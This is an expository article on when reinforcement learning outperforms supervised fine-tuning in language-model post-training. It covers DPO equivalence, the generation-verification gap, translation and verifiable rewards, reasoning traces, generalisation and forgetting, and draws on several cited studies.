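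The standard model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that a reader prefers output $y_1$ to $y_2$ as $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Developers choose the reward $r$ that makes the observed choices most likely, then use RL to maximise expected reward plus an entropy bonus. The optimum is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)}$$

Direct training skips the reward model and uses the language model's own log-probability, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, in place of the reward $r$. Suppose the only possible outputs are "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the mat", and readers prefer the first 80% of the time. The reward model then scores the first sentence higher by $\log 4$, and RL makes it four times as probable as the second, 0.8 against 0.2. Direct training gives the same probabilities, because $\sigma(\log 0.8 - \log 0.2) = 0.8$.

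With a KL penalty instead of the entropy bonus, the direct route becomes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. The proof still holds if the language model can represent the optimum.

Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for SFT. The SPIN method trains a model to raise the probability of each reference relative to that of a text the model has just sampled. In a linear version of SPIN, the sampled text contributes a REINFORCE update with a constant reward. This update is zero on average, so the expected total update is exactly that of SFT.

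### Why the longer route still won

The experiments contradicted the theory. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. The direct route was ordinary (offline) DPO, and the longer route was online DPO. For the longer route, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Because both routes use the same optimiser, they differ only in their training data, but this also means that the experiment doesn't test policy gradients or compare RL with SFT on references.

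Online DPO's win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. The gap stayed about the same when both methods had only a fraction of the comparisons. A second pass of offline DPO didn't close it, and online DPO could further improve a model that had already finished offline DPO on the same data.

Five explanations were available, and the researchers found evidence against each:

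| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The model's own samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons |
| Offline DPO strays too far from the starting model | Both methods used the same regulariser; in earlier studies, an added KL penalty closed only part of the gap |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate |
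| Reward models can learn from more varied data | Online DPO still helped when all the comparisons came from one model's samples |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar text, so the cause lies elsewhere |

Some of this evidence is weak. The test with three times as many samples can't rule out the explanation, because the extra samples would change little if the original ones had already made the optimisation easy. Swamy and colleagues themselves say that several of these factors may contribute.

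"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" favours the explanation that RL does better when there is a generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an output is simpler to learn than producing it. For example, checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simple rule from relatively few preference comparisons, and RL then searches only among models that are optimal for some simple rule. DPO searches among all models, including the many that fit the comparisons for complicated reasons.

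This is compatible with the equivalence proof, since a reward and its optimal model can determine each other without being equally easy to learn. The score a language model gives a next token has to reflect every way the text could continue. For a prefix $s$ and a next token $a$, the optimal score is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ starting with } s,a} e^{r(y)}$$

The reward model only has to learn $r$. RL then derives $Q$ from $r$, while DPO has to learn $Q$ directly from the comparisons.

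Two findings fit the explanation well. When a reward model picked the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the language model did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Judging summaries apparently takes little capacity. The researchers also predicted that the advantage would disappear on tasks where checking is as hard as producing, and they tried two:

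- **Two-word summaries.** With almost nothing to plan, choosing the words is about as simple as judging them. Online DPO gained at most about 1 point.
- **Summaries scored by ROUGE-L.** To predict this score, a reward model would have to memorise the references, and anyone who had memorised them could simply write them out. Online DPO gained nothing, while another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

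Neither test isolates the gap between checking an output and producing one. Two-word summaries leave less room for one model to outperform another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict the score without seeing the reference, so it may simply have been inaccurate. Still, this explanation predicted both results in advance, which the other five don't obviously do.

If the explanation is right, learned rewards should add little when judging an output takes the same knowledge as writing it. This is probably true of recalling an obscure date, since a reward model that hasn't learned the date can't identify it as correct. The advantage of learned rewards should be larger for tasks that need long plans, and it should vanish with unlimited data.

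### Rewards with information the references lack

The equivalence proof assumes that the reward comes from the same data as direct training, but in many current uses of RL it doesn't. Running code against tests provides information that no reference solution contains, and so does a metric trained on thousands of human ratings.

Translation shows both the appeal and the limits of such rewards. CometKiwi, a 2022 metric trained on human judgments, scores a translation by comparing it only with the source sentence. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested it on difficult pairs of translations, where it had to pick the one that people had rated higher. With only 550 million parameters, CometKiwi roughly matched the two best general models on German and beat them on Chinese. A small model can therefore judge translations well if it has learned from enough ratings, as we would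 expect if there were a generation-verification gap.

Current translation systems use this kind of reward after SFT. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes 200,000 steps of SFT on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, followed by RL on several metrics at once, including MetricX, used without references, and the overlap metric chrF. Some rewards applied to individual spans of text to improve credit assignment. *MT-R1-Zero* rewards quality only when the output has the required format, and its quality reward can combine BLEU with CometKiwi.

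*Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that RL consistently outperformed SFT in legal translation when models reasoned before translating. It suggests that rewards are a better way to teach a model to reason about a text. The evidence from general translation is less clear. SFT overtook reference-free GRPO on several languages after three passes over the references, and RIVAL's first learned reward led to worse translations than SFT. Extra information in the reward helps only while the reward stays accurate on the new kinds of output the model produces during training.

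### A starting model that sometimes succeeds

Even a perfect checker cannot help RL if every sample fails. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compared starting points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths. The original model showed the target behaviour in 3.9% of its answers, compared with 26.6% for a version first given suitable SFT. RL with a sparse reward taught the behaviour only to the SFT version, but with a denser reward both versions learned it and ended above 85%, far higher than SFT alone had reached.

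At a success rate of 3.9%, a group of eight samples would contain at least one success about 27% of the time, so that run might have succeeded with larger groups or longer training. The result suggests that a success rate well above zero can still be too low for a given compute budget.

### Short answers that a program can check

Mathematics and code suit RL because a program can score any number of attempts with very little compute. But SFT can use the same checker through rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples solutions from the model, keeps the correct ones, and fine-tunes the model on them. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared this method with GRPO on the same problems.

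Each problem gives a range of integers, applies a series of filters and transformations, and asks for a single integer, such as a count or a median. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 67.3% of the test problems. The SFT method and GRPO drew the same number of samples on two of the three training sets. Chaudhry tried nine configurations of the SFT method on each training set and only one of GRPO, so poor tuning of SFT is unlikely to explain the results.

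| Training problems | SFT on correct samples | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| 73 that the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of them, the SFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. This is probably partly because the SFT data was imbalanced. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples came from hard problems, because models rarely solve them. GRPO draws new samples throughout training and stops learning from problems once every attempt succeeds. By the end of training on the mixed set, 61% to 70% of its groups produced no update, up from less than 30% at the start.

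Fresh samples explain some of the gap. Three rounds of SFT, each on samples from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points on the third training set. Chaudhry points out that in earlier studies where filtered SFT performed close to GRPO, the model generated new samples at every iteration. A limit on the number of samples per problem might also have helped SFT, but the study didn't include one.

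The correctness check mattered. A random reward lowered accuracy to 47.7%, and a reward for giving any explicit final answer lowered it to 63.7%, though each result came from a single run. GRPO made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 98% of a subset of the test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

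This result comes from one synthetic task and one small model. The advantage also depends on answers being short enough to match exactly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that right-or-wrong rewards collapsed for long reference answers.

### Reasoning steps that nobody has written down

Maths textbooks usually print a tidy solution and leave out the false starts and checks that led to it. Supervised fine-tuning on such solutions can teach only what they contain, while reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers lets the model work out its own intermediate steps.

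In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions to about 20,000 maths problems. In one version of the data, people wrote the solutions, which were short and sometimes skipped steps. In others, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote them, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They also ran GRPO on the same problems with the same number of updates, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two maths benchmarks and on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark unrelated to the training data.

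| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 |
| SFT on human solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| SFT on Qwen3-32B's final solutions | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 86.6 | 19.7 | 44.0 |
| SFT on Qwen3-32B's full reasoning | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 |

RL did better than SFT when the references left out the reasoning, but much worse when they included it. SFT with reasoning gave the best result, but that reasoning had to come from a stronger model. Ren and colleagues got similar results with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason largely through RL. For developers without a stronger model, RL is one of the few ways to create such data.

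The comparison doesn't establish how well GRPO could have performed. The researchers didn't match total compute, and they caution that GRPO is sensitive to reward design and to a collapse in sample diversity.

### Performance outside the training data

The widely repeated claim that SFT memorises while RL generalises comes from a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues, described in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision-language model on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. SFT did well on situations like those in training but poorly on others, while RL with an outcome reward did well on both kinds. The model still needed SFT first to stabilise its output format. In medicine, *Reasoning Before Translation* reports that a study called Med-RLVR found RL 8 points more accurate than SFT on multiple-choice questions unlike those in training.

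*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the conclusion, reporting that plain SFT generalises as well as RL or better when its training data are suitable. Experiments by Ren and colleagues suggest how earlier comparisons could have gone wrong. When they trained on Qwen3-32B's full reasoning for maths problems, the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fell from 37.5% to 14.8% after 20 steps, then rose to 55.1% by step 640. Researchers who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that SFT on maths harms coding.

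The content of the training data mattered less than one might expect. Full reasoning traces from a simple arithmetic game, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, raised the 14-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score to 91.5%, which is hard to explain as memorisation. But coding performance never recovered under SFT on the human solutions, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing from the full maths traces. It copied the length of the reasoning and often got stuck in loops.

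SFT's reputation for poor generalisation therefore comes largely from short training, weak references and small models. On-policy data may still help by itself. *One-Token Rollout* reports better generalisation than SFT after adding sampled tokens to supervised training, with no new references.

### Keeping earlier abilities

RL's most consistent advantage is in preserving abilities that the training doesn't target. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for SFT and GRPO, with no KL penalty, and tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the SFT models had lost more of their earlier abilities than the GRPO models. The difference was largest in maths, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop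 on the unrelated benchmarks.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the starting model's, measured by KL divergence. The researchers also trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same parity. In that network, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while measures of how much the parameters had changed explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

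RL moves the model less than SFT does because it trains on the model's own samples. Suppose that for a picture of an even digit, the network outputs "four" with probability 0.3, "eight" with probability 0.1, and odd digits the rest of the time. The closest distribution that is always correct keeps the ratio between the two even answers, giving "four" 0.75 and "eight" 0.25. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.92. SFT with "eight" as every label would also make the network always correct, but with a divergence of 2.30.

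Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradient converges to the closest correct distribution. Real training only approximates this. In the example, the expected REINFORCE update raises the logit of "four" three times as fast as that of "eight", so the ratio of their probabilities would drift.

They also found that RL isn't strictly necessary to limit forgetting. SFT on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the starting network forgot even less than RL did, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. Learning from incorrect answers didn't explain RL's advantage either. On the science questions, a version of RL that used only correct samples preserved abilities about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that trained on both correct and incorrect answers forgot about as much as SFT.

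*Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that SFT forgets more than RL, but in its simulations SFT could forget less when the starting distribution had a single peak. RL did better when there were several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model with many abilities. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that, after fine-tuning on school maths, safety and helpfulness fell as KL divergence grew, but less in larger models.

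Forgetting matters most when the starting model has abilities worth protecting. Shenfeld and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions, whereas Ren and colleagues started from one with only general pre-training. Long SFT on full reasoning slightly improved that model's instruction following, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model fully carried out from 20% to 54%, compared with 23% after SFT on the final solutions alone. Ren and colleagues didn't measure this for GRPO, so it is unknown whether RL would have avoided the increase.

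### When the reward is overlap with one reference

Training on BLEU or ROUGE with a single reference meets few of these conditions. The reward is computed entirely from the output and the reference, and SFT already trains on every word of the reference, so the reward adds no information about the task. A summary has no short correct answer that a program can check. There are usually no hidden reasoning steps for the model to discover. Whether the base model sometimes succeeds depends on the task. T5's translations received usable rewards from the start, while most of its answers on NarrativeQA didn't.

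RL on an overlap metric can still improve a model, because the equivalence proof doesn't cover this case. The model with the highest expected ROUGE differs from the one that makes the references most likely, and only RL trains on prefixes the model generated. These differences allow small gains like the one RL produced after SFT on WebNLG.

RL on ROUGE may also preserve earlier abilities better than SFT does, since it too learns from the model's own samples. GRUE tests each model only on the task it was trained for, so it would not have detected this benefit. The benefit would matter little for a T5 model used only to summarise news.
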